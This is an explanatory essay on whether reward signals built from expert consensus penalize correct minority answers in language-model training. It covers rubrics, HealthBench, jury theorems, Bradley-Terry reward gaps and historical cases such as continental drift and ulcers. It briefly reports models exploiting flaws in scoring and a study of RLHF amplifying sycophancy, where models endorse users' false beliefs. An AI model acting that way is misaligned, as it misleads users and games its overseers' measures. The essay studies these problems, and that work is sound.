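# Do reward signals built from expert consensus penalize correct minority positions?

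## How expert judgement becomes a reward, and what the question asks

A reward signal is the number that a language model is trained to increase. Developers often compute it from expert approval. For example, doctors compare a model's answers to medical questions or write down what a good answer should contain, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that meet their standard. The model learns some of what the experts know when they are right, but when most of them are wrong, a correct answer can score lower than one that repeats their mistake, and the model then gives the correct answer less often. The question is how often this happens, how large the penalty is and what developers can do about it.

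Expert consensus here means the answer that most or all of the consulted experts endorse, whether by vote, discussion or published guideline. A correct minority position is a true answer to a factual question that fewer than half of the consulted judges endorse. Training on consensus is usually sensible. Even Kaul and Khurshid (2026), who criticize the use of consensus in medical AI in *Position*, grant that a majority verdict tends to have a lower average error than the average individual clinician. But a reward built from agreement contains nothing to distinguish the cases where the majority is wrong.

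### From a score to a changed model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers usually then train it on example answers written by people, and finally on scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this last stage for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The field calls the model a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard to raise its score may exploit flaws in the scoring instead of improving.

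Many recent systems compare answers within a small group. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) draws eight answers to each medical question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose seven of the eight answers repeat a mistaken consensus and earn 1, while the eighth is correct and earns 0. The correct answer then receives about −2.5, and each mistaken one about +0.35. If the reward had followed the truth, the signs would be reversed and the correct answer would be reinforced most strongly. If all eight answers repeat the mistake, their rewards are equal and this calculation makes none of them more or less likely.

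### Comparisons, rubrics and answer keys

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) groups current reward training methods by whether they use human feedback, checkable answers or rubrics. Expert agreement can influence the reward in any of these groups.

With human feedback, raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, often a converted language model, that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Liu and colleagues give an example from a dataset called PRISM. For a question about who is president of South Africa, one answer named Jacob Zuma and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. The dataset records that preference, and it would have recorded the opposite choice in the same form if the rater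 had wrongly believed that Zuma was still in office. The reward model then scores answers that no rater has seen, so a mistake that many raters share can spread well beyond the questions on which they made it.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader, usually another language model, uses to mark an answer point by point. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen answers per prompt and had a small OpenAI model mark them. In one version of their method, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer satisfies divided by the total weight, with an "essential" criterion counting 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3. Language models wrote most of these rubrics from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision. Such a grader checks only whether an answer matches each criterion, so a false criterion can go undetected.

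An answer key is even simpler, and Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the known solution. In mathematics and programming, a proof or a test run can establish that solution, but in medicine somebody has to decide what goes into the key. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question from a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, ended a patient's repeated pancreatitis. The right choice was that the drug was effective, with low certainty. They ran the question through two automated language-model checks previously used to validate a medication benchmark's answers against official drug labels, and the checks accepted "ineffective" as correct. When they attached the case report, the same model chose the right answer. This is one purpose-built example, a drug label is a regulator's document rather than a poll of doctors,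 and pharmacists also review that benchmark's questions. Still, the example shows how scoring can treat an approved text as the truth.

Developers mix these methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes training that uses rubrics alongside answer keys and training that uses rubrics where no answer key exists.

### HealthBench, and agreement as a filter

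HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversation, uses expert-written rubrics on a large scale. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a test of their own company's medical assistant. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the total positive points available and limited to the range 0 to 1.

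One of their examples concerns a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gave 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducted 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant earned only the points for fluids and incurred the deduction, so its total was −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes a score of zero.

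HealthBench sorts its criteria by the quality they test. Ravichandran and colleagues describe one of these qualities, "accuracy", as being factually correct and consistent with current clinical knowledge, including suitable signals of uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. Being correct and being consistent with current knowledge usually amount to the same thing, but a correct minority position meets only the first requirement.

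A smaller part of HealthBench rests explicitly on agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 34 "consensus criteria", with 30 distinct wordings, on matters such as emergency referral and the expression of uncertainty. At least one positive consensus criterion applies to 3,671 conversations, and OpenAI labels this subset "Validated by 2+ physicians" in a chart of model scores. But as Kaul and Khurshid point out, the physicians' consensus covered only whether a criterion was relevant to a conversation. In a separate step, usually two physicians judged whether a particular answer met the criterion, and they disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

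Critics of HealthBench disagree about how closely its criteria should follow medical guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted the criteria without any formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence, and proposes generating criteria from authoritative guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid worry about too much deference to guidelines. In HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built on conversations that medical professionals started, they traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies put doctors' adherence to guidelines in practice at only about 55% to 60%. Some of that gap surely reflects outdated training and ignorance, so it does not measure how often doctors have good reason to depart from a guideline. But it suggests that experts may follow guidelines more closely when they write criteria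 than when they treat patients. Generating rubrics from guidelines would remove some individual writers' errors, but it would also tie the reward more closely to the guideline wherever the guideline is wrong.

HealthBench began as a test, but researchers have since used it for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 of its conversations, using the physicians' rubrics as the reward. The model scored 34.8% on 1,000 held-out conversations, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a grader's unguided ratings. Those scores were also based on physicians' rubrics, so the gain measures a closer fit to what physicians asked for.

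Other groups use agreement to choose what to train on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health assistants. They took their reward-training conversations from HealthBench's consensus subset, reasoning that criteria raters agree on give a reliable target with little random variation. The reward came from RubricsTree's own criteria, which a panel of nine had settled jointly. Scores of three small models rose by 40% to 67% in relative terms. Agreed labels are less noisy, but low variation shows only that the judges agree. Judges who rely on the same evidence or training can make the same mistakes, and these correlated errors also produce very little variation.

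ConRub-Med applies the filter to the criteria. Three language models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question, a fourth model screens and groups them, and only criteria that all three proposed are kept. Up to ten of these go into the rubric, along with two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness. No physician votes at this stage, and the rule is stricter than a majority vote, since a criterion proposed by only two of the three models is dropped. Such caution makes sense because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an incorrect criterion affects the marks of every answer to its question. Requiring unanimity should remove a mistake that only one model makes, but it offers much less protection against a mistake that all three learned from the same medical literature.

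Their results were mixed. With yes-or-no marking, the model trained on unanimous rubrics scored 32.7 on HealthBench's hard subset, while those trained on a single model's rubrics scored 23.6 to 26.0. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, the unanimous rubrics led to a lower score than the single-model rubrics, 64.8 compared with 71.6 to 72.6, and all were below the starting score of 76.4. The complete ConRub-Med method raised the PubMedQA score from 64.8 to 71.8. Each variant was trained only once, so the reversal may be chance, but a better score on HealthBench's physician rubrics did not guarantee a better score on PubMedQA's answer key.

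### Whose minority, and what kind of penalty

"Minority" can mean the practitioners who hold a view that most of their profession rejects, or the raters who disagree with most of the others a developer hired. Evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the other. Suppose 30% of a profession holds the correct view and a developer draws two raters at random. Both will hold the mistaken view 49% of the time, they will split 42% of the time, and both will hold the correct view 9% of the time. When two raters split, there is no majority, and the median number of physicians per judgement in HealthBench is two. The raters' professions matter too. One physician and eight health researchers or engineers curated RubricsTree, so a view that nearly every physician holds could have been held by only one of the nine.

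Some training methods ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. No experts are involved. If six of eight samples agree, the other two are in the minority only in the sense that the model is less likely to produce them, and they may well be what every textbook recommends. Experiments of this kind can show what happens when a reward favours a common error, but not how often experts make one.

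One form of the penalty is an inversion, in which a correct dissenting answer scores below the wrong majority answer. ConRub-Med gives +1 for content that is correct by the criterion, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Suppose a rubric has twelve criteria, one of them false. A majority answer that meets all twelve averages 1.0. An answer that correctly contradicts the false criterion and meets the rest averages 0.83, or less if the grader also marks it down for factual correctness. An answer that meets the rest but avoids the disputed subject averages 0.92, which is more than the correct dissenting answer gets. Group-relative training can turn these small gaps into large penalties, because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the scores. In a group of eight where the other seven answers all score 1.0, the dissenting answer's normalized score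 is −2.5, the same as if it had scored zero.

An orthodoxy discount is milder than an inversion. It occurs when a correct but unorthodox answer scores below an equally good orthodox one, as when two treatments work equally well but the rubric names only one. Neither answer is false, but repeated training still moves the model towards the familiar one. Detecting a discount requires two equally good answers that differ in familiarity, while detecting an inversion requires a question on which the majority is known to be wrong.

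Whether a penalty is fair also depends on how an answer presents the minority view. A doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance that a guideline is mistaken can reasonably recommend the guideline's treatment and mention the doubt. Stating flatly that the guideline is wrong would overstate the evidence, even if later research proved the claim right, so a lower score might be fair. It would be harder to defend a lower score for reporting the 30% chance. HealthBench allows some credit for reporting such doubts, since several of its criteria reward suitable expressions of uncertainty. An answer key that accepts only one option allows no credit for them unless the options themselves express the uncertainty, as in the ivacaftor question.

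The question excludes disputes about values because they have no correct side for a reward to penalize. Kaul and Khurshid object to using clinicians' opinions as a measure of truth, but they accept people as the final arbiters of empathy, social norms and ethics. Excluding value disputes rules out much of HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify its consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, although the individual models' figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Many criteria mix these types. For example, whether an answer should send someone to hospital depends on how likely the danger is and how many needless visits are acceptable to save one life. Only the estimate of danger can be true or false, and a minority of doctors can be right about it.

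## Theory: when adding up votes buries a correct minority

The usual mathematical case for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every judge must have the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct answer. The judges' errors must also be independent, so that learning one judge is wrong tells you nothing about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows (in odd numbers, to rule out ties).

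If 11 judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 25% of the time with 11 judges and about 2% of the time with 101.

Dissent is common even when all of Condorcet's assumptions hold. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases. In such a group the minority is almost always mistaken, so a reward that penalizes it rarely does harm.

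### Judges who share their evidence

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because even judges who have never met often share evidence and training. Because of these common causes, Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are rarely both true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If we consider each body of shared evidence separately, the judges' remaining errors may well be independent, but on some bodies of evidence a typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If we average over all the evidence, a typical judge is competent, but the errors are no longer independent.

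For example, suppose the evidence is sound on 90% of questions, and each judge answers these correctly with probability 0.8. On the other 10%, shared misleading evidence lowers that probability to 0.3. The judges' average accuracy is 75%. With 11 fully independent judges of that accuracy, the majority would be right 96.6% of the time. Here it is right 89.7% of the time (98.8% on the sound questions and 7.8% on the misleading ones). Adding judges raises accuracy only slightly, to a peak of about 90.2% with 19 judges. Accuracy then settles at 90%, because the majority of a large panel is almost always right on the sound questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. About 30% of a large panel holds the correct view on the misleading questions, so that view stays in the minority however many judges are added.

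In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved the general result that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The 10% in the example is invented, and the theorem does not determine the real figure for medicine or any other field.

Even dependence that looks mild can produce this ceiling and make agreement weaker evidence. In the example, the correlation between one judge being right and another being right is only 0.12. If 11 independent judges with 75% accuracy all agree, the odds that they are wrong are 1 to 177,147, but a unanimous panel of 11 in the example is wrong about 2.5% of the time. When the panel splits, the majority is still more likely to be right, but the minority is right about 11% of the time, and a reward that sides with the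 majority penalizes the minority in those cases.

The size of a split can carry useful information. With thousands of judges, the sound questions would produce splits close to 80–20 and the misleading ones splits close to 70–30. Someone who knew those figures could identify the misleading questions and side with the minority on them. In practice, nobody knows the figures beforehand. The method would also fail if misleading evidence lowered each judge's accuracy to 0.2, because both kinds of question would produce 80–20 splits. But recording only the majority verdict rules the method out entirely because, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, it reduces the whole panel to a single bit.

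Shared error can vary by degree rather than fall into two distinct kinds. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model language models that vote on true-or-false statements, with a hidden factor that makes some statements harder for all of them. The strength of this factor is ρ, and each model is right with probability α. Even the best possible rule for combining an unlimited number of votes then has an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.5, this minimum error rate is about 12%. In their medical example, models judged whether transport along nerve fibres runs in both directions, which it does. A panel of the strongest models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got this wrong because most of its GPT models made the same mistake. A mixed panel from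 several companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right.

Measurements on language models show stronger dependence than the 90–10 example assumes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine AI judges was 0.39. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) sets out a standard formula for how many independent votes N voters are worth: N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between votes. The nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These figures are relevant to rewards that use several AI graders in place of a panel of doctors. They do not carry over to the doctors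 themselves, because human experts may be less alike than language models, many of which learned from overlapping text.

With more than two possible answers, a correct view held by fewer than half the judges can still win. If 40% choose the correct answer and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong ones, the correct answer gets four times as many votes as any other. It loses if enough of the wrong votes go to the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses.

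### What a reward model learns from a split vote

A reward model turns such votes into a score, called the reward. The most common method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the correct answer's reward exceeds the mistaken answer's by d, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). This is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when d is 1.

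Let q be the share of raters who actually prefer the correct answer, and s the share that the reward model predicts. Training chooses d to minimize the average of −ln s over the raters who prefer the correct answer and −ln(1 − s) over the others:

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is s − q, so the minimum lies where the prediction equals the actual share. Solving for the reward gap gives

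d = ln(q/(1 − q))

If 30% of raters prefer the correct answer, its reward minus the mistake's is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The correct answer therefore scores lower than the mistake, which is the inversion described in the previous section. Only the difference between the rewards matters, as Liu and colleagues note, because adding the same number to both doesn't change the predictions.

The formula depends only on how many raters are on each side, so a rater who has read the decisive trial counts the same as one who is repeating a textbook. Collecting more votes from the same population does not help, because it only makes the estimate of −0.85 more precise.

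Majority labels make the problem worse. If a developer asks many raters to compare two answers but records only the winner, a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. The mistaken answer then appears to win every time, and the best-fitting value of d is minus infinity. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem in datasets that record a single choice for each pair, where the preference can wrongly appear certain during training.

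The damage is smaller if the majority labels come from many separate small panels, because some panels will by chance contain more of the better-informed raters. With q = 0.3, a panel of three produces a correct majority 21.6% of the time, which gives a reward gap of −1.29. A panel of eleven does so 7.8% of the time, which gives a gap of −2.47. So a developer who enlarges the panels to reduce noise also increases the penalty on questions where most raters are wrong. Soft labels (a later section describes trials of them) would restore the gap of −0.85. They preserve the strength of the disagreement, but the mistaken answer still scores higher.

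### How optimization enlarges the gap

The next stage trains the policy to earn this reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the standard formulation that penalty is β times a measure of distance called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a small β makes movement cheap. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study what happens to minority preferences:

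new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

For two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(d/β), which equals (q/(1 − q)) raised to the power 1/β. With q = 0.3 and even starting odds, the odds on the correct answer become 3 to 7 at β = 1 and about 1 to 4,800 at β = 0.1. The table gives the probability of the correct answer after training for other levels of support, again from even starting odds.

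| Raters who prefer the correct answer | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 10% | 1.2% | about 1 in 3.5 billion |

A result about screening shows how extreme the last column is. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that each independent check an answer passes multiplies its odds of being correct by a fixed ratio, the checker's chance of accepting a correct answer divided by their chance of accepting a wrong one. Training at β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten such checks in a row, by checkers who each accept the correct answer with probability 0.3 and the mistaken one with 0.7. The developer has consulted the raters only once, so the policy ends up far more certain than the votes justify.

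The result also depends on the starting model. With q = 0.3, a model that starts out giving the correct answer 99% of the time still gives it about 98% of the time after training at β = 1, but only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1. A model that starts at 1% falls to 0.4% at β = 1. Lopsided starting odds are common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the models' relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer answers have lower probabilities.

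Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy trained on a 51–49 split gives only the majority's answer. They propose a different penalty that makes the policy give each answer as often as raters prefer it. That is a sensible goal for matters of taste, but on a factual question where 30% of raters are right, the model would give the correct answer 30% of the time.

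The policy formula applies to any reward, including one from a rubric. In the twelve-criterion example from the previous section, one false criterion made the correct dissenting answer score 0.17 lower than the majority answer. At β = 0.1, if both answers started out equally likely, the model would give the correct answer about 16% of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect which answer is kept. If every correct answer scores below every mistaken one, this method returns a correct answer only when all N draws are correct. If each draw is equally likely to be correct or mistaken, ten draws are all correct once in 1,024 attempts on average, whether 49% of raters prefer the correct answer or 1% do.

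### The condition for amplification

Real answers differ in more than correctness, and some correct answers will score higher than some mistaken ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition that allows for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any property of an answer, including agreement with a mistaken consensus.

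Each answer has a weight of exp(reward/β). (Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their notation means stronger optimization.) Training makes the mistaken view more common if, and only if, the starting model's mistaken answers have a higher average weight than its other answers, or equivalently, if stating the mistaken view has a positive covariance with the weight under that model. The shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of the mistaken view, so a model that almost never makes the mistake will hardly change under mild optimization.

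When optimization is mild, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When it is strong, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correct answer gets a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten mistaken answers get 0 and one in ten gets 2, perhaps because it is unusually well written. The correct answers have the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.2. At β = 2 their average weight is also higher, 1.28 compared with 1.17, so training makes them more common. At β = 0.5 the average weights are 2.72 for correct answers and 6.36 for mistaken ones, so training on the same rewards makes the mistaken answers more common, which a developer who checked only average rewards would miss.

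Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward gap to the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), over all pairs of a correct and a mistaken answer. The side that wins most pairs can therefore have the lower average reward. For example, if the mistaken answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour the correct side. A correct minority position could escape the penalty if some ways of presenting it persuade nearly everyone.

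To test the condition, they took many factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, choosing the best of N answers increased sycophancy on those questions as N grew, and reduced it on the others. The researchers wrote the false beliefs into the users' messages, so the percentages do not show how often reward models favour a mistaken consensus among experts.

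### More than two answers, and raters who know different things

So far each reward gap has come from two answers and one share of votes. With several answers, raters who know different things can produce a less obvious result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Its main examples are differences in raters' preferences and instructions. The definition also covers knowledge, because whether a rater has read a recent trial affects the choice, and the reward model receives only the question and the answers.

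They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two answers, this is majority rule. With more than two, an answer can win without being most raters' first choice.

Suppose raters rank four answers to a medical question: the correct treatment, a harmful treatment that most of them favour, and two poor alternatives. The 30% who have read the trial know about the harm, so they rank the correct treatment first and the harmful one last. The other 70% rank the harmful treatment first and the correct one second. The correct treatment beats the harmful one 30% of the time and each poor alternative every time, for an average of 77%. The harmful treatment beats each of the other three 70% of the time. The correct treatment therefore gets the higher reward, even though it loses to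 the harmful one by 70 to 30 in a direct comparison.

The same arithmetic can also make a correct majority lose. In a second case, 70% of raters are well informed and rank the correct treatment first and the mistaken one second, while the other 30% rank the mistaken treatment first and the correct one last. The mistaken treatment now averages 77% and the correct one 70%. So the outcome depends partly on which other answers the developer includes in the comparisons. It also depends on whether raters report their true preferences. In the first case, the 70% could make their favourite win by ranking the correct treatment last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts give raters an incentive to misreport in this way.

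A Borda count ignores how strong the reasons behind a preference are. In the paper's example, an AI system advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to score that information lower. Yet the few who need it would gain far more than the others would lose. Differences in knowledge can have the same effect when a few raters have conclusive evidence and many have only a weak impression.

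They also find that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds only random noise that has the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers. This condition covers raters who make random mistakes, but not raters who all learned the same false claim, because their error always favours the same answer.

Better analysis of the votes alone can't fully solve this. Every rater could make the same choices whether the 30% or the 70% are right. The comparison data would then be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those data must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related impossibility for average utility. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal that raters disagree but not who is right. Telling the two cases apart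 requires something from outside the comparisons, such as a later trial, a record of each rater's past accuracy or an assumption about how informed people answer.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The sign of the penalty depends on fewer assumptions than its size. For two answers, any model that predicts a higher share of votes for the higher-scoring answer, and an even split for equal scores, will rank the mistaken answer first when q is below one half. Only the figure of −0.85 depends on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model used a normal curve instead of the logistic one, the gap would be −0.52 on the normal curve's scale.

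The collapse at small β depends heavily on the training method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same aggregation problem. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a related method that replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability of winning a comparison. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward implicit in DPO has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With q = 0.3 and a penalty weight of 0.1, an ideal IPO policy that started at 50% would give the correct answer about 12% of the time, compared with 0.02% under the Bradley-Terry reward. If the data contained only majority labels, the IPO figure would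 be about 0.7% and the Bradley-Terry figure would be zero.

All these results describe training that runs to its optimum with unlimited data. Actual training often stops early, which leaves the policy closer to its starting point. Finite data can push the rewards in either direction.

The derivations also assume that the reward model can learn a separate score for every answer to every question, whereas real reward models generalize across questions. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the question and answer. If raters generally favour answers with careful evidence, a reward model might learn to score evidence highly and so favour a well-supported dissenting answer that most raters would reject. But generalization can also increase the penalty. In the 90–10 example, raters prefer the consensus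 answer 80% of the time on sound questions and 70% of the time on misleading ones, for an average of 79%. A reward model whose only feature was agreement with the consensus would learn a gap of −1.32 against dissent on every question, a larger penalty than the −0.85 that the raters' votes on the misleading questions alone would produce.

Finally, the calculations treat q as fixed, although it can depend on how an answer is written. An answer that only contradicts a guideline might persuade 30% of doctors, while one that describes the new trial and explains the older error might persuade 55%. At 55%, the reward gap would be +0.20, and optimization would make the correct answer more common. Whether this happens depends on how well raters can follow the evidence and how much time they have. A mistaken answer can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and its reward would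 rise too.

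## The historical record: how often expert consensus was wrong and dissenters right

We can learn how often most experts are wrong about a question while a minority is right only from the record of past disputes. Historians have reconstructed some of these disputes in detail, and medical researchers have counted how often clinical trials overturn practices that doctors already use. Neither set of cases is a random sample, because historians tend to choose famous disputes and researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts.

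### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved thousands of kilometres apart. Most geologists rejected the idea. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) describes American earth scientists as united against it, although the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly was an exception.

*Continental Drift* (O'Hara, 2018) summarizes Wegener's evidence, which came from several fields. Fossils of the same fern occur across the southern continents. Mountain belts that end at one coast of the Atlantic resume on the other. Glacial deposits in places that are now warm make sense if those places once lay together over the South Pole. Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents are made of lighter rock that floats on denser rock, so a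 land bridge across a deep ocean could not simply sink.

Wegener was wrong about other things. He attributed the continents' movement to tidal forces and the Earth's equatorial bulge, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also thought the North Atlantic was nearly closed until about two million years ago, but it began to open many tens of millions of years earlier. To support his date, he matched ridges of glacial debris in Europe and North America, which O'Hara calls a major mistake. The critics were right about the forces and the dates, but these errors did not show that the continents had stayed in place.

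By 1929 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents and carries them along. Geologists now accept a version of this. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes points out that geologists at the time read and cited Holmes widely, yet American opposition continued. She therefore rejects the common explanation that drift failed for lack of a mechanism. In her view, it conflicted with what American geologists already believed about the Earth's crust and about scientific method. They thought a careful scientist should weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener appeared to argue for only one. In 1933 two American geologists proposed narrow land bridges instead. The proposal won wide acceptance, although the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

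O'Hara's simpler explanation is that most of the evidence for drift was in the Southern Hemisphere, and few American geologists had seen it. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* gives this some support by describing Wegener's early supporters as almost exclusively from the Southern Hemisphere. If O'Hara is right, the American geologists' errors were correlated because most of them lacked the same evidence.

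New measurements settled the matter. In the 1950s, British geophysicists found that the magnetism of old rocks recorded movement relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Others then predicted that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges while the Earth's field repeatedly reverses, the rock should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. Survey data confirmed the stripes by 1966. An April 1967 report, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, still described geologists as split. Most experts took about 50 years to accept Wegener's central claim, and Jeffreys still rejected it in 1976.

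Historians disagree about whether rejecting continental drift was reasonable in the 1920s. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the view that the papers presented against Wegener at a 1926 symposium justified rejecting every theory of moving continents. A geologist of the time could reasonably have given drift a low probability, but the evidence hardly justified dismissing it.

### Ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

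In the early 1980s most gastroenterologists believed that excess acid was the main cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or upper intestine. They had good evidence. Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy* reports healing rates of more than 90% with drugs that neutralize or suppress acid, compared with about 30% with a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

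The Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and from 1981 he worked on them with Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes what followed. In a study of 100 patients, all 13 who had a duodenal ulcer, in the upper intestine, had the bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1983 Marshall submitted the results to an Australian gastroenterology meeting, whose organizers accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist who later became a leading researcher on the bacterium, recalled thinking Marshall was a madman.

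At that stage the evidence was only a correlation, and the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall swallowed a culture and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer. In 1988 he, Warren and others published stronger evidence from a trial. They randomly assigned 100 infected patients to one of two ulcer drugs, each with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one because it groups patients by whether their infection cleared rather than by their assigned treatment. Other teams then found similar results with different drugs.

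In February 1994, about 11 years after Marshall's rejected submission, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient infected with *Helicobacter pylori*. The panel's statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), still described a causal link as hard to establish, partly because most infected people never develop an ulcer. The panel could endorse the right treatment before it was sure of the cause because the drugs reduced relapses so much.

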